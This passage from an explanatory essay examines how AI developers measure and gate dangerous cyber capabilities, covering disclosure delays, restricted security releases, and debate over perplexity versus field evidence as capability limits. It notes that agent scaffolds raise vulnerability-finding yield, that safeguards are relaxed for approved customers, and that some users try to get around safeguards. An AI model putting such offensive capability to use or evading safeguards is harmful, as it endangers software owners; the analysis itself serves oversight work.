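The delay mainly affects readers outside the process. Government testers can examine an unpublished flaw and run the exploit themselves, so 30 days may be enough to establish that a model can do something dangerous. Astra needed 41 hours for the browser. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" on August 7 to a Critical rating 25 days later, on September 1, and released the model two days after that.

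Thirty days is a tight limit for measuring the size of a gain. A study that can detect a 1.5-fold gain would require 780 hours of checking, which would take five full-time reviewers almost four weeks. That excludes the time needed to set up the test and deal with false reports, and maintainers would hardly have begun to respond within the thirty days.

Testers also have far less time for elicitation than users will have later. Mythos Preview's yield rose more than twelvefold when Anthropic coordinated its agents and let them search more code. If someone invents a scaffold like that six months after a release, the model's rating may be out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Developers should retest older models when scaffolds improve, especially those they had cleared.

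A developer can partly remedy the delay in publication by publishing a cryptographic hash of its report as soon as it reports a flaw. The hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the report's contents. After the flaw is fixed, the developer publishes the report, and anyone can confirm that the text matches the hash. A match proves that the developer had the report on the earlier date, but not that a model found the flaw without help. It also doesn't show how many false reports there were.

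### Restricted release as a test

A restricted release can produce field evidence before a general release. Shao reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for advanced security work, and planned to extend access to the programme's other customers over the following weeks. OpenAI started by giving a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind.

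These programmes exist mainly to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls this head start a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. Fixing flaws in that time makes the later release safer, whether or not anybody measures the gain.

A restricted release is a weak test of how criminals would use a model, because approved customers are mostly defenders. They search their own products or systems they have permission to attack, while a criminal looks for whichever target is easiest. Approved customers also tend to have more staff and money than most organisations, so their results may overstate what an ordinary defender would achieve.

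Approved customers may also be using a different product from the one the public will get, because developers relax safeguards for them that would block legitimate security work. A dangerous result under those conditions shows what the model can do, but not how often the public version would do it. If nothing bad happens among a few dozen carefully selected customers, that is also little evidence about what will happen among millions of users, some of whom will try to get around the safeguards.

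Customers also often publish only their successes. Developers could correct this by requiring customers, as a condition of early access, to record how much code they searched, what they spent, how many candidates they reviewed and rejected, and what the old model found on a randomly chosen part of the same code. Customers could submit these records in confidence, and the developer or an outside body could publish the totals. Records from even ten customers would give a far better estimate of the gain than the public record of 2026 does. They would also show when a low yield came from a lack of reviewers.

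A developer should decide in advance which results would stop the general release. Otherwise the restricted period ends when a competitor releases something similar, regardless of the evidence.

### A yardstick for capability limits

In late 2026, leading developers began arguing about a more general measure. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after they have shown adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

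perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better.

Perplexity takes fewer resources to measure than a field count and doesn't depend on reviewers or reporting rules. Testers can also use unpublished text to prevent memorisation. Because perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, companies could see a limit approaching.

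Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much better at long jobs without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep adding capability that way.

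The vulnerability discovery results support Kaplan's first objection. Perplexity is a property of the model alone, so coordinating Mythos Preview's agents didn't change it. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have missed the jump in yield, which matters a great deal to anyone whose software the agents are searching.

A field measure would capture the scaffold, the tools and the budget as well as the model. But a count of the flaws found would make a poor limit. The count falls as maintainers fix old flaws, so the same model would appear less dangerous each year, and companies could release stronger models without exceeding the limit. A company could also lower its score by searching less, reviewing fewer candidates or choosing well-audited code, all of which are easier than making a model worse at predicting text.

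Field evidence would work better as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Companies could agree to apply the next level of safeguards after any verified attack on a fully defended browser that a model carries out without human guidance, regardless of the model's perplexity. The absence of such an attack would not count as clearance, because field evidence can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Companies would still need outside testers, because a developer that doesn't look for such attacks won't find any.

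For a continuous measure, companies could turn real work into tests while the answers are still secret. OpenAI already does something similar in AI research, testing models on 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%. Security teams have plenty of material for an equivalent test, since Anthropic's open-source scan had more than 5,000 confirmed findings without a patch in November. Testers could run old and new models on frozen copies of some of that code and count how many flaws each one misses. Claude models found those flaws, so the test would favour Claude, and a fair version would need findings from several developers and from human researchers. It would also need the same strict security as any frozen copy with unfixed flaws.
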